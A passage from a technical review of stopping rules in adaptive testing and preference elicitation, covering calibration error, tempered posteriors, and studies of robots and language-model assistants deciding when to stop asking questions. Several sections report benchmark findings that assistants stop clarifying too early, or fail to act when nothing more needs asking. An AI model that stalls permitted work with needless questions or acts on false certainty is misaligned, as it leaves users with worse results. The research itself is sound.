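Apart from selection, a test can overstate its precision because the usual standard error leaves out the error in estimating the item parameters. Cheng and Yuan (2010), in *The Impact of Fallible Item Parameter Estimates on Latent Trait Recovery*, simulated a test in which everyone answered the same 40 items. With 2,000 people in the calibration sample, the reported standard error was about right for average test takers, but 21% too small for people two standard deviations below the average and 36% too small for people two above it. A test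 that understates its standard error by 36% would stop with about 41% of the information it needs.

Calibration error probably explains only part of that gap, because the gap was still 36% at the upper extreme with a calibration sample of 200. The hardest item had a difficulty of only 0.8, and anyone who answered everything correctly received a fixed score of 4. Giving people that score widens the spread of the estimates however accurately the developers calibrate the items.

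### Tests that choose their own length

Patton, Cheng and colleagues (2013) directly examined how calibration error affects test length in *The influence of item calibration error on variable-length computerized adaptive testing*. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2020) report in *The Impact of Item Calibration Error* that small calibration samples in that study led to overstated information and shorter tests than large samples did. The simulations covered samples of 500, 1,000 and 2,500 people and a case with no calibration error, according to a summary by Kuang, a student, in *Xiaoxue's Review*.

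Kuang writes that calibration error affected test length when the test stopped at a target standard error, but not when it used a 95% confidence interval for ability. Tests that only pass or fail people usually stop once such an interval excludes the pass mark. People far from the mark finish quickly and people close to it continue to the maximum length, which may be why calibration error made so little difference. A stable length doesn't guarantee correct decisions, though, and Patton and colleagues also found that calibration error affected how accurately the tests classified people.

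Sun and colleagues studied tests that identify which skills a person has mastered. With five skills, there are 32 possible profiles. The computer keeps a posterior over these profiles and stops the test when the most probable one reaches a set probability. This rule is very close to one that limits the chance of recommending the wrong option. They simulated 2,000 examinees taking tests of up to 30 items from a bank of 300, with a stopping probability of 0.7 or 0.8. They added random errors to the item parameters, with a standard deviation of 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and repeated each combination of settings 25 times.

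The study compared three models of how skills lead to correct answers:

- In the all-or-nothing model (DINA), a person who has every skill an item needs answers correctly unless they slip, and anyone else answers correctly only by guessing. Each item has one slip probability and one guessing probability.
- In the multiplicative model (RRUM), each missing skill multiplies the chance of a correct answer by a penalty between 0 and 1.
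- In the additive model (CRUM), each skill adds a fixed amount to the log odds of a correct answer.

Under the all-or-nothing and multiplicative models, calibration errors generally shortened the tests and reduced the share of people whose profile the test identified correctly. They had little effect under the additive model. The table shows the factor by which the calculated test information was too high, with a stopping probability of 0.7.

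| Standard deviation of the errors | All-or-nothing, weak items | All-or-nothing, good items | Multiplicative, weak items | Additive, weak items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 1.02 |
| 0.2 | 18.8 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 1.04 |
| 0.3 | 45.5 | 8.4 | 9.9 | 1.08 |

Raising the stopping probability from 0.7 to 0.8 did little to prevent premature stopping. It made the tests longer when the item parameters were correct or nearly correct, but had little effect on length when the errors were larger. A single answer that is given far too much weight can move the posterior past both thresholds at once.

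### Why the form of the model matters

In the all-or-nothing model, the weight of an answer depends on the ratio of two probabilities, and that ratio has no upper limit. If a weak item's slip and guessing probabilities are both 35%, a correct answer should multiply the odds that the person has the skills by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9. But if calibration puts both probabilities at 1%, the same answer multiplies the odds by 99. The average log ratio, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence behind the information measure in the table, rises from 0.19 to 4.5, a factor of 24, and keeps growing as the estimates approach zero. If the errors are normal and independent with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five of the 300 weak items will have both estimates at 1% or below, and the computer picks those items first.

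The additive model works with log odds, where an error of 0.3 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by only 1.35, too little to make the answer to a weak item look nearly conclusive. Sun and colleagues tentatively suggest instead that overestimates and underestimates cancel when the model adds its parameters. Cancellation is unlikely to be the main reason, because the sum of two independent errors with standard deviations of 0.3 has a standard deviation of 0.42, larger than that of either error alone.

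The comparison may also be unfair, because the study appears to have added errors of the same size to probabilities in two of the models and to log odds in the additive one. An error of 0.3 in a probability moves it by 30 percentage points, but the same error in log odds moves a probability of one half by only about 7 points. The additive model may have done well partly because its errors changed its probabilities less. The 45-fold figure shows what can happen with very bad parameters, not what a typical calibration produces.

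Nájera, Sorrel and colleagues (2025), in *Variable-Length Cognitive Diagnostic Computerized Adaptive Testing in Small-Scale Assessments*, avoided this problem by simulating the calibration itself, with samples the size of a school class or a few classes. The answers followed the all-or-nothing model, and the test stopped when the leading profile had a posterior probability of at least 80% and it had covered each skill with three items. The table gives the results for five skills and weak items, which people with the skills answered correctly 60% to 80% of the time and people with none of them 20% to 40%.

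| Source of the item parameters | Average items | Profiles identified correctly | Posterior too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 23.6 | 83% | 1.00 |
| Calibration on 25 people | 14.0 | 31% | 2.30 |
| Calibration on 50 people | 18.5 | 53% | 1.50 |
| Calibration on 100 people | 21.6 | 68% | 1.21 |
| One error rate for all items, from a calibration sample | 39.5 | 80% | 1.00 |
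| One error rate, from the person's own answers | 36.7 | 71% | 1.21 |

With a calibration sample of 25 people, the test stopped almost ten items sooner than with the true parameters and misclassified more than two thirds of examinees, although its stopping rule implied that it would misclassify at most a fifth. The same small sample reduced accuracy much less when the items were good, meaning that people with the skills nearly always answered correctly and people without them rarely did. With those items, the test used 12.0 items and got 93% of profiles right, compared with 11.2 items and 98% with the true parameters.

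In the row for 100 people, the test is only two items shorter than the one with true parameters, but its accuracy is 15 percentage points lower, so test length alone can understate the problem. Bad estimates make the computer choose worse items and weight the answers wrongly, so the test would probably need more than 23.6 items to reach 80% accuracy. Wilson's searches with estimated parameters showed the same pattern.

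The model with one error rate for all items is a simplification, because real items differ. Its posteriors were still well calibrated, even when Nájera and colleagues made half the items easy to slip on and the other half easy to guess. Even a small sample can estimate a single number well, and if all items have the same estimated error rate, the computer can't favour items whose estimates happen to be too low. But the test was much longer, taking 39.5 items where 23.6 would have been enough with perfect knowledge. For a preference learner, this suggests that one well-estimated noise level may be safer than a separate estimate for every kind of query.

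The last row of the table is the closest match to a preference learner with a new person and no data from other people. If the person's first few answers fit one profile perfectly, the best-fitting error rate is zero, and the posterior probability of that profile jumps to 100%. Nájera and colleagues used a prior that keeps this estimate away from zero, but with weak items the posterior was still 21% too high.

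### Carrying the uncertainty into the test

A test can also keep its detailed model and allow for uncertainty in the item parameters. Fink and colleagues compared three ways of doing this against the usual practice, which treats the estimated parameters as exact. They simulated a bank of 300 items, calibration samples of 100, 300 and 500 people, and 1,000 test takers at each of 13 ability levels.

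The simplest method subtracts the bias that calibration error is likely to cause in the ability estimate. A second version also changes item selection by averaging each item's information over plausible values of its parameters and of the person's ability. This favours items that are informative across a range of values and counts against steep items that are informative only in a narrow one. The fully Bayesian method stores thousands of plausible parameter values for each item and uses them to choose items and update the posterior for ability.

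The usual practice produced its largest bias, 40% of a standard deviation of ability, for test takers of extreme ability when the calibration sample had 100 people. In the most extreme cases, the simple correction reduced the bias by 33%, the version with changed item selection by 69%, and the fully Bayesian method by 84%. With samples of 300 or 500, the first two methods barely improved on the usual practice, while the Bayesian estimates had almost no bias. The Bayesian method was also the most precise in every condition and took less than half a second between items.

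Some of this advantage may come from the calibration rather than the test. The Bayesian method calibrated the items with a hierarchical model, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average of the bank, while the other methods used maximum likelihood. In the earlier example with 90 items, such a model would pull the estimates of 1.2 back towards the true value of 1, leaving less chance error to capitalise on. The study doesn't separate the two effects.

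All of these tests had a fixed length of 20, 30 or 40 items. Fink and colleagues list premature stopping among the dangers of ignoring calibration error, but they did not test whether their methods prevent it, and they leave variable-length tests to future work. All their simulated answers followed the two-parameter model, so the results apply only to uncertainty about parameter values when the model's form is correct.

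*Bayesian Active Questionnaire Design for Cause-of-Death Assignment Using Verbal Autopsies* (2023) builds uncertainty into the stopping rule. In a verbal autopsy, an interviewer asks relatives about a dead person's symptoms so that a program can assign a likely cause of death. An existing rule ends the interview when the probability of the leading cause is above one threshold and that of the runner-up is below another. The paper warns that this can end the interview too early if the program uses single best estimates of uncertain parameters. It instead computes the probability that the rule would be satisfied, taking all the uncertainty into account. Suppose the threshold for the leading cause is 80%, and half of the plausible parameter values put that cause at 95% while the other half put it at 70%. The average is 82.5%, which is enough to stop, but there is only a 50% chance that the leading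 cause passes the threshold. A designer who required a 90% chance would continue the interview.

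## Studies with people and with deployed assistants

Most of those adaptive tests used simulated examinees whose answers followed a known model. Real people's mistakes don't follow a formula, so stopping rules also need to be tested with real people. Few studies do this, and the clearest one uses demonstrations instead of questions.

### A robot that judges when it has seen enough

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had people show a robot what to do in particular situations, and let the robot decide when it had seen enough. The robot computes a posterior over reward weights using the Boltzmann model of inverse reinforcement learning. It adopts the best policy for the most probable weights and then estimates how much that policy might lose:

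regret = (V_best − V_robot) / (V_best − V_random)

V is the average total reward a policy earns. If the best policy earns 10, the robot's policy earns 8 and random moves earn 2, the regret is 0.25. A user can therefore state a tolerance as a percentage rather than in raw units of reward.

The robot doesn't know the true reward, so it draws many reward functions from its posterior, computes its regret under each one and sorts the results from lowest to highest. It stops when the value 95% of the way up the list is no more than a tolerance ε. This value, known in finance as the value at risk, is a stricter test than expected regret. If the regret is 0 with probability 90% and 0.5 with probability 10%, expected regret is only 0.05, but the 95% value is 0.5. With a small number of draws, this value could be too low by chance, so the robot uses an entry slightly further up the list, such as the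 961st of 1,000 instead of the 950th.

This adjustment allows for error in sampling the posterior, but the posterior itself may be wrong. For the A/B learner that wrongly assumes 90% accuracy, the 95% bound on regret is already zero after two answers that agree. The robot also normalises its weights, so it can't compensate for a wrong β by rescaling them. Trinh and colleagues leave tuning β for each person to future work.

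The first tests of the rule used optimal demonstrations in four simulated settings, including a grid and a road with traffic. In the grid and driving tasks, the robot was almost always right about whether it had seen enough demonstrations, at every tolerance from 0.1 to 0.5. A simpler rule, which stopped once the robot's policy had stayed the same for several demonstrations, was much less accurate, because several similar demonstrations can leave a wrong policy unchanged. An older guarantee that does not rely on the posterior would have required about 180,000 demonstrations in the grid for a tolerance of 0.3.

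In a smaller experiment, Trinh and colleagues made some of the demonstrations suboptimal. The rate of false stops stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and then rose. The number of demonstrations the robot requested showed no clear trend, varying by only about 6% in either direction. Similarly, the A/B learner hardly lengthened its sessions when answers became less accurate.

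Eleven people then taught the robot in the grid and driving tasks, with a tolerance of 0.3. On average, 14% of their demonstrations in the grid and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal, both below the level at which false stops became common in simulation. The robot stopped after demonstrations in 22% of the states in the grid and 25% in the driving task, over 60% fewer than in the simulations. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people chose more informative demonstrations than the simulator, which picked states at random. Participants rated the final policies 4.31 and 4.15 out of 5 on average, higher than they rated two other stopping rules, but the differences were not statistically significant.

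The user study is weak evidence about false stops. It reports ratings, not how often the true regret exceeded 0.3, even though participants worked from explicit reward functions. The rule stopped only 22 times, so even if every stop was sound, the data would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 13%. The reward functions used only features that the robot could measure, so the study tested imperfect demonstrations but not missing features. Some other robots are designed to detect missing features from corrections that their models don't account for.

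### Human answers to questionnaires

Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) report a much larger test, using recorded answers, in *VISTA*. Their system infers a person's values from survey answers and uses them to steer a language model towards the choices that person would make. Their main data come from 5,652 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey, 848 of whom they kept for testing. The system summarises each person by 32 hidden numbers and keeps a posterior over them. It asks the question that should reveal most about the person's other answers, and stops when the expected information from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of that from the best first question.

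The system stopped after 6% of the questionnaire, and its predictions of held-out answers improved 94% as much as they would have with the person's full set of answers. With standard adaptive testing, they improved at most 42% as much. Two features may explain the system's success. Xu and colleagues fitted the response model to thousands of real respondents, so it reflects how consistently people answer. The threshold is also a ratio, so an error that inflates every information score by the same factor cancels out.

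Even with an average of 94%, the system could have stopped much too early for some people. The held-out answers come from the same survey as the answers the system used. A habit that affects all of a person's answers, such as agreeing with most statements, would therefore help the system predict the held-out answers just as a real preference would. Because the respondents had already finished the survey, the test can't show how people behave when a system chooses their questions.

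Studies with live participants often fix the number of queries rather than let the learner decide when to stop. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) updated its posterior after every answer but always asked ten queries per task. The 25 participants in *CRED* (2026) answered six per task. Such studies can show whether a robot chose good queries, but not whether it would have stopped at the right time.

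### Assistants with an explicit posterior

Some language-model assistants also keep a posterior over the user's preferences. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*, pair a language model with Pep, a small Bayesian model that learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together, such as a wish for formal language and for precise definitions. After each answer, Pep updates its posterior over the user's preferences, including those the user has not been asked about. The language model then writes a reply to fit the predicted profile.

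Pep always asks five questions. With simulated users, its replies achieved 77% to 87% of the improvement that full knowledge of the user's preferences would give. Replies based on the average person's preferences, with no questions asked, achieved 72% to 82%. In a separate comparison, five well-chosen questions closed only 24% of the gap between the average profile and the user's true one. Pep could use its posterior to help decide whether a sixth question is worthwhile, but it does not. Bose and colleagues warn that real users may give noisy or inconsistent answers.

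*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, which decides when to stop asking questions. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weights each one. REVOIR simulates the user's possible answers to a question, estimates how much they would improve its next action, and asks only if the improvement is worth the user's effort.

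In a benchmark of household tasks with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6% better than an assistant that always asked, so asking more questions does not always give a better result. In another test, users could correct the assistant after it acted, and REVOIR often calculated that asking first had no advantage, so stopping early can be the right decision in such cases.

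REVOIR was tested on simulated users who differed from its internal user model, but its calculation still covers only the meanings that the language model proposes. If the user's real intention is not among them, REVOIR can undervalue a question, just as the A/B learner assigned no value to asking about an option missing from its model.

### When ordinary assistants stop

Most assistants have no explicit posterior or stopping rule. The language model either writes another question or starts the task. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tested whether assistants asked clarifying questions and found an average score of 24.2%. Twelve older models scored below 10%, while the newest models at the time scored between 62% and 81%.

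In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) studied shoppers who don't yet know everything they want. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, and everyone needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. So a shopper who can't answer a direct question may still have a preference that an assistant can help them discover.

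The main experiment used 100 simulated shoppers for each of three catalogues: clothes, films and books. Each shopper had a target item, taken from a real person's purchases or ratings, but at first knew only some of the preferences that matched it. An assistant could talk to the shopper for up to five turns before it searched the catalogue and recommended five items. The main outcome was whether the shopper then picked the target.

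OpenAI's gpt-5.2 ended 37% of conversations after two turns. In one example, a shopper looking for a dress said they were open to any sleeve length and flexible on colour. After one round of clarifying questions, the model summarised the request and proposed to start its search. Saracay and colleagues call this pattern an execution bias, meaning that the model is too cautious about using the shopper's time and tries to do more of the work alone. The study does not report how often a shopper's flexibility led to an early stop.

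Early stopping did not always go with poor results. On clothes, gpt-5.2 led the shopper to the target 56% of the time, the best result of the five models. On films it succeeded only 21% of the time, but its success rate was only 31% even with every preference stated at the start, so missing preferences explain little of that failure. On books the figures were 6% and 60%, so further conversation could help much more there. The simulator also sometimes failed to recognise which feature a question was about, so the study may understate how useful the models' questions could be.

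Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, tested six models on 341 software projects. Each project began with a request of about 13 tokens (words or parts of words) and had 193 detailed requirements on average. Each model could question a simulated client for up to 20 rounds before writing a requirements document. One type of client gave precise answers, another gave vague ones and a third changed its mind. The table compares two of the models. The document score is the share of requirements that the document covers minus the share it contradicts.

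| Client | Model | Typical rounds | Questions that clarified a requirement | Document score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | GPT-5.6-Sol | 2–3 | 36% | 0.84 |
| Precise | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2–3 | 52% | 0.44 |
| Changes their mind | GPT-5.6-Sol | about 6 | 15% | 0.66 |
| Changes their mind | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2–3 | 23% | 0.32 |
| Vague | GPT-5.6-Sol | 14–15 | 8% | 0.68 |
| Vague | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2–3 | 26% | 0.31 |

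GPT-5.6-Sol adjusted the session length to the client, while Gemini-3.1-Pro stopped after about the same number of rounds with everyone. Gemini scored 0.31 with vague clients, which means its documents missed or contradicted at least 34% of the requirements. It stopped even though a relatively large share of its questions were still producing useful answers. Clients who changed their minds often revealed new requirements only after several rounds, so a model that stopped after two or three would usually miss them.

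The number of questions doesn't explain the whole difference in scores, because GPT-5.6-Sol also wrote the best documents when it asked nothing. But its questions did improve the resulting software. When a coding agent worked from a document written after questioning rather than without it, the agent's score rose from 0.27 to 0.42 on games, from 0.54 to 0.94 on small apps and from 0.38 to 0.66 on websites. The questions were useful overall, but these results don't show whether another one would have been worth asking when the model stopped.

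### Three explanations of an early stop

An assistant may stop early because it is falsely certain, because training has made it reluctant to use the user's time, or because it correctly judges that the answer would not matter. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can make that last judgement. In one kind of problem, a group must choose an apartment, and one of the group's preferences is unknown. If the same apartment is best whatever that preference is, the value of information is zero and the model should act.

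The test contains 4,320 problems about apartments, meetings, allocating objects and matching partners. The model should act in half of them, and in the rest it should ask a question or, if no solution meets the requirements, propose changing the requirements. The problems come in matched pairs, and an exact algorithm determines the right decision for each problem.

GPT-6-Astra made the right decision 93% of the time. Of its 321 failures, 303 were on problems where it should have acted. It failed on 14% of those problems and on fewer than 1% of the others. For Claude-5-Sonnet, the figures were 22% and 4%. When the problem is fully spelled out, these models are therefore much more likely to fail to act when they should than to act too soon. In a related test, clearer instructions about the form of the response raised the share of pairs in which GPT-6-Astra got both decisions right from 77%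 to 98%.

These problems list every possible preference and have no user whose time is at stake, so they can't show why an assistant stops asking questions in a real conversation. There is indirect evidence for false certainty. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how confident they were in each of four answers, only one of which could be right. Those figures should have added up to 100%, but they added up to between about 198% and 315% when the model treated the answer as its own. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents ask fewer questions when they reason for longer, and are worse than REVOIR at judging when a question would help. Longer reasoning may make a model more committed to its first interpretation, but these results could also reflect a reluctance to ask.

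Other evidence suggests that training and instructions affect how much a model asks. In *HumanAgencyBench*, one model asked fewer clarifying questions when almost anything was added to the request, even a word limit. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) studies how to train assistants to clarify requests without requiring more effort than users choose to spend. Training can also make a model ignore the answers it receives. When Bose and colleagues trained a model by rewarding only its final reply, on mathematics problems it learned to ask every user the same questions.

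There are several possible explanations for why gpt-5.2 stopped early. It was instructed to keep messages brief and to end the conversation once it felt confident, so it could have been following instructions, wrongly confident, or repeating a habit from training. A general reluctance to ask questions is unlikely, because it asked a median of nine, more than most of the other models, though in fewer turns. A fifth of its questions only confirmed what the shopper had already said. It may also have taken "flexible" to mean that the shopper had no preference, when the shopper had not formed one yet. That would be a misspecified response model, though an implicit one.

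GPT-5.6-Sol's sessions ranged from two or three rounds to fifteen under the same limit, which rules out that it stops after a fixed number of rounds. Gemini always stopped after two or three rounds, which could be because it uses a fixed number or because it becomes confident after a few answers from any user. An experiment could test these explanations by recording the assistant's confidence when it stops, varying what it is told about how much time the user has, and continuing some sessions past the point where it would have stopped.

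| Explanation | Confidence when it stops | If the user says they have plenty of time | If the session continues anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certainty | High but often wrong | Asks about as many questions | The result improves |
| Trained reluctance | May be low | Asks more, if training has taught it to adapt | The result improves |
| Correct judgement | High and usually right | Asks about as many questions | The result hardly changes |

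Neither Chen and colleagues nor Saracay and colleagues ran all these comparisons. Their data show that assistants often stop asking while important preferences are still unknown, but can't distinguish stops caused by false certainty from stops caused by trained reluctance. The data also can't show how many of the stops were correct, because some of the missing preferences might have taken more effort to find than they were worth.

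### Whether users notice

User satisfaction is a poor substitute for such an experiment. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation. The researchers prepared the recommendations in advance so that two of the three broke a stated requirement, for example by offering to install a lock in two weeks when the user needed it within one.

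People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for those who had not. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, while the others accepted 39%. Participants accepted faulty recommendations more often when the error was in a part of the decision that a question had addressed (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%).

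Some of the extra satisfaction was deserved, because the recommendations followed the preferences people had just expressed. But an assistant that asks two sensible questions and then stops too early could still receive good ratings and few complaints. If its developers trained it on those ratings, they would reinforce stopping early.

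## Tempered posteriors: making each answer count for less

If a learner trusts answers too much, the simplest remedy is to make every answer count for less. A tempered posterior does this by raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

P(ω | answers) ∝ P(ω) × P(answers | ω)^η

The tempered update is Bayes' rule at η = 1 and leaves the prior unchanged at η = 0. For values in between, n answers move the odds about as far as ηn answers would under Bayes' rule. Tempering multiplies every candidate's divergence D(ω) by the same factor, so the best-fitting parameter doesn't change. The posterior needs more answers to concentrate on that parameter, and in smooth models its standard deviation grows by a factor of 1/√η.

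The table applies this to the A/B learner that assumes 90% accuracy and stops when its expected regret falls below 2.

| η | Lead at the stop | Average queries, answers 60% right | Wrong choices, answers 60% right | Average queries, answers 90% right | Wrong choices, answers 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.8 | 30.8% | 2.4 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 13.4 | 16.5% | 5.0 | 0.02% |
| 0.25 | 8 | 37.0 | 3.8% | 10.0 | under 0.001% |
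| 0.18 | 10 | 48.3 | 1.7% | 12.5 | under 0.001% |

At η = log 1.5 / log 9, or about 0.18, each answer multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 9, as it would under the correct model. But calculating this η requires knowing that the answers are 60% accurate. A rough guess of η = 0.5 nearly halves the number of wrong choices. The learner then stops at a lead of four and computes an expected regret of 1.2, but the true value is 16.5. If each query costs 1 unit, a learner with the correct model would stop at the same lead, so tempering can make a learner stop at the right time even though it is still overconfident.

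Tempering wastes queries if the model is right. At 1 unit per query, setting η to 0.5 loses 1.4 units on a person whose answers are 90% accurate and saves 4.7 units on one whose answers are 60% accurate. This setting is worthwhile only if more than about 22% of people are the less accurate kind.

Tempering belongs to a wider family of generalised Bayesian updates, which replace the likelihood with any measure of loss:

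P(ω | answers) ∝ P(ω) × exp( −η × total loss of ω on the answers )

When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the generalized posterior is the tempered posterior. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* summarises the case that Bissiri, Holmes and Walker made for generalized posteriors in 2016. When no member of the model is true, the analyst can still look for the parameter with the smallest expected loss. Doubling the loss would not change that parameter, so the target does not determine the scale of the loss, and the analyst has to set it separately through η.

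### Tempering the forecast as well as the posterior

The learner uses its response model both to interpret answers and to forecast the value of the next answer. If only one of these calculations uses η, the learner's forecasts don't match its updates. Under the logistic rule, raising the answer probabilities to the power η and rescaling them to sum to one gives the same rule with ηβ in place of β. For the A/B learner with η at 0.18, the tempered forecast therefore assumes 60% accuracy.

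Suppose the learner stops when the expected information gain of the next query falls below 0.02 bits, and the answers are really 60% accurate.

| What the learner tempers | Forecast gain of the first query | Lead at the stop | Average queries | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 bits | 3 | 8.1 | 23% |
| Posterior and forecast | 0.03 bits | 4 | 13.4 | 16.5% |
| Posterior only | 0.53 bits | 12 | 59 | 0.8% |
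| Forecast only | 0.03 bits | 1 | 1 | 40% |

A learner that tempers only its posterior predicts half a bit of information from a query that will give it 0.03 bits, so it continues long after its queries have stopped being worth asking. It makes few wrong choices, but only because it asks 59 queries. A learner that tempers only its forecast stops too early, because it reaches 90% confidence after one answer and then predicts almost no information from a second.

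The effect of consistent tempering depends on the stopping rule. With a threshold on expected regret, a smaller η never reduces the number of queries. With a penalty in bits for each query, tempering also lowers the value of each query, so it can end the session sooner. At 0.04 bits per query, the untempered learner keeps asking until it has a lead of two, while the learner with η at 0.18 asks no questions. If the learner uses the one-step value of information, tempering can't prolong the session, because the one-step value of a second answer is zero at every η.

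*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) uses η in both calculations. Its Gibbs expected information gain measures how far the tempered posterior would move from the prior on average, weighting each possible answer by its tempered probability. The gain falls to zero as η does, so when answers barely change the posterior, asking another question has little expected value. In the A/B example, this gain equals the information gain of the correct 60% model.

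### How statisticians choose η

The usual Bayesian method for choosing η, picking the value that best predicts the data, fails in just the cases where tempering is needed. Grünwald and van Ommen show this in a regression experiment. For each data point, they toss a fair coin. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is noise around zero. On tails, both x and y are zero. The learner's hypotheses are polynomials of degree up to 50, which include the best curve, the flat line y = 0. The learner estimates the noise level from the data but assumes it is the same at every point.

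The points at zero lie exactly on the right line, so they halve the learner's estimate of the noise variance. This makes the scattered points look more informative than they are. With 100 points, the ordinary posterior favoured curves that bent to follow the noise and predicted badly. When the learner saw only the scattered points, for which its noise model is correct, it predicted well. A preference interview could produce similar data by mixing very easy queries with hard ones. Perfect answers to the easy queries would lower the estimated noise, and the learner would then give too much weight to the answers to the hard ones.

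Grünwald and van Ommen choose η with an algorithm called SafeBayes. It goes through the data in order for each candidate value of η, and scores the tempered posterior on each new answer before adding that answer:

score(η) = sum over i of E{ −log P(answer i | ω) }, averaged over the η-posterior after i − 1 answers

SafeBayes picks the η with the lowest score. It takes logarithms before averaging over the curves, while the ordinary Bayesian method averages the probabilities first. A mixture of many bad curves can predict better than any single curve in the model, and the ordinary score favours such a mixture, so it tends to select an η close to 1. SafeBayes counts each curve's errors separately, which favours a posterior that has settled on good curves. In the experiment it chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often real data have this structure.

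*A comparison of learning rate selection methods* tests SafeBayes against three alternatives:

- Holmes and Walker choose η so that the expected information gain from the real data equals what ordinary Bayes would gain if the model were true.
- Lyddon and colleagues match the tempered posterior to a form of bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by reweighting the observed data. With one parameter, their formula reduces to η = J/K, the fraction of the necessary answers after which an untempered learner stops.
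- Syring and Martin resample the data many times and adjust η until the 95% intervals from the resamples contain the original estimate 95% of the time.

When the only error is a wrong variance, the ideal value is J/K, which is a quarter in the earlier ratings example. In simulations of this kind, the methods of Lyddon and colleagues and of Syring and Martin kept the coverage of 95% intervals close to 95%. SafeBayes and the Holmes and Walker method did so only when the error in the variance was small.

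A harder test used a regression in which the noise was a hundred times larger for some observations than for others, while the model assumed equal noise.

| Method | Average η, 100 observations | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average η, 400 observations | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
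| Lyddon and colleagues | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

The method of Lyddon and colleagues made each observation count for more than it would under Bayes' rule, probably because only about five of the 100 observations had the largest noise, too few to estimate K well. The resampling method did best, which is unsurprising because it adjusts for coverage, but nobody has proved that it always works.

### What ten answers can show

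These tests used at least 100 observations, and most preference sessions end long before that. SafeBayes does little for the A/B learner when the learner has only one person's answers. If the first two answers agree, the SafeBayes score is lowest at η = 1, so the learner stops as it would without tempering. That happens in 52% of sessions at 60% accuracy. In another 25%, the first two answers disagree and the next two agree. All values of η then have the same score, and SafeBayes breaks ties by choosing the largest. So at least 77% of sessions end within four answers, and the learner chooses wrongly in 31% of those.

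Forcing the learner to collect ten answers would help, but ten are too few to set η precisely. If all ten concern the same query, a person with 60% accuracy will split them eight to two or more unevenly 18% of the time, and so look like someone with 90% accuracy.

Earlier users can supply the missing data. If accuracy is a and mistakes are independent, two answers to the same query disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), so the designer can estimate a from how often they disagree. Suppose 24 of 50 earlier users contradicted themselves on their first two answers, while the model predicts that nine would. The 95% range for accuracy is then 50% to 78%, which puts η between 0 and 0.58. Fifty people are therefore enough to show that η should be well below 1, but not to choose its value. The designer should use only the first two answers of each session, because the stopping rule guarantees that the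 last two agree.

Pooling gives everyone the same η, even though some people answer more accurately than others. Suppose half of the users are 90% accurate and half are 60% accurate. Their first two answers disagree 33% of the time, which corresponds to a single accuracy of 79% and an η of 0.61. With that η, the learner waits for a lead of three before stopping. It asks the accurate users 3.7 queries on average and almost always chooses correctly for them, but it chooses wrongly for 23% of the less accurate users. A pooled value is still much safer than none, and in the adaptive tests of Nájera and colleagues, a single pooled error rate kept the posterior well calibrated. A better system could start from the pooled η and lower it for people who contradict themselves.

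### Experiments on choosing robust queries

Barlas and colleagues tested tempering on a preference problem. A simulated person compared two baskets, each containing some amount of three goods, and marked a point on a scale from 0 to 1 to show which was better and by how much. The learner asked ten queries and then predicted the person's answers to new pairs. In one condition, the learner's model was correct. In another, 40% of the answers had a large amount subtracted from them. In the last, the answers were four or ten times as noisy as the learner assumed. The table gives the prediction error, averaged over 50 runs, with η = 0.6 whenever the learner used tempering.

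| Method | Correct model | Corrupted answers | Understated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tempering | 0.144 | 0.205 | 0.346 |
| Tempered posterior and query choice | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.322 |
| Tempered posterior, ordinary query choice | 0.169 | 0.189 | 0.354 |
| Tempered posterior, random queries | 0.131 | 0.155 | 0.354 |

The standard errors are between 0.01 and 0.03, so tempering clearly beats ordinary Bayes only when answers are corrupted. With understated noise, the condition closest to the A/B example, the improvement could be chance. This is partly because the paper measures error by comparing random draws from the learner's predictions with random draws from the person's answers, so the person's own noise keeps the error from falling below a certain level. The improvement was easier to see on a score that penalises overconfidence, where lower is better. With understated noise, that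 score fell from 9.5 to 6.4 at η = 0.2 but hardly changed at η = 0.6.

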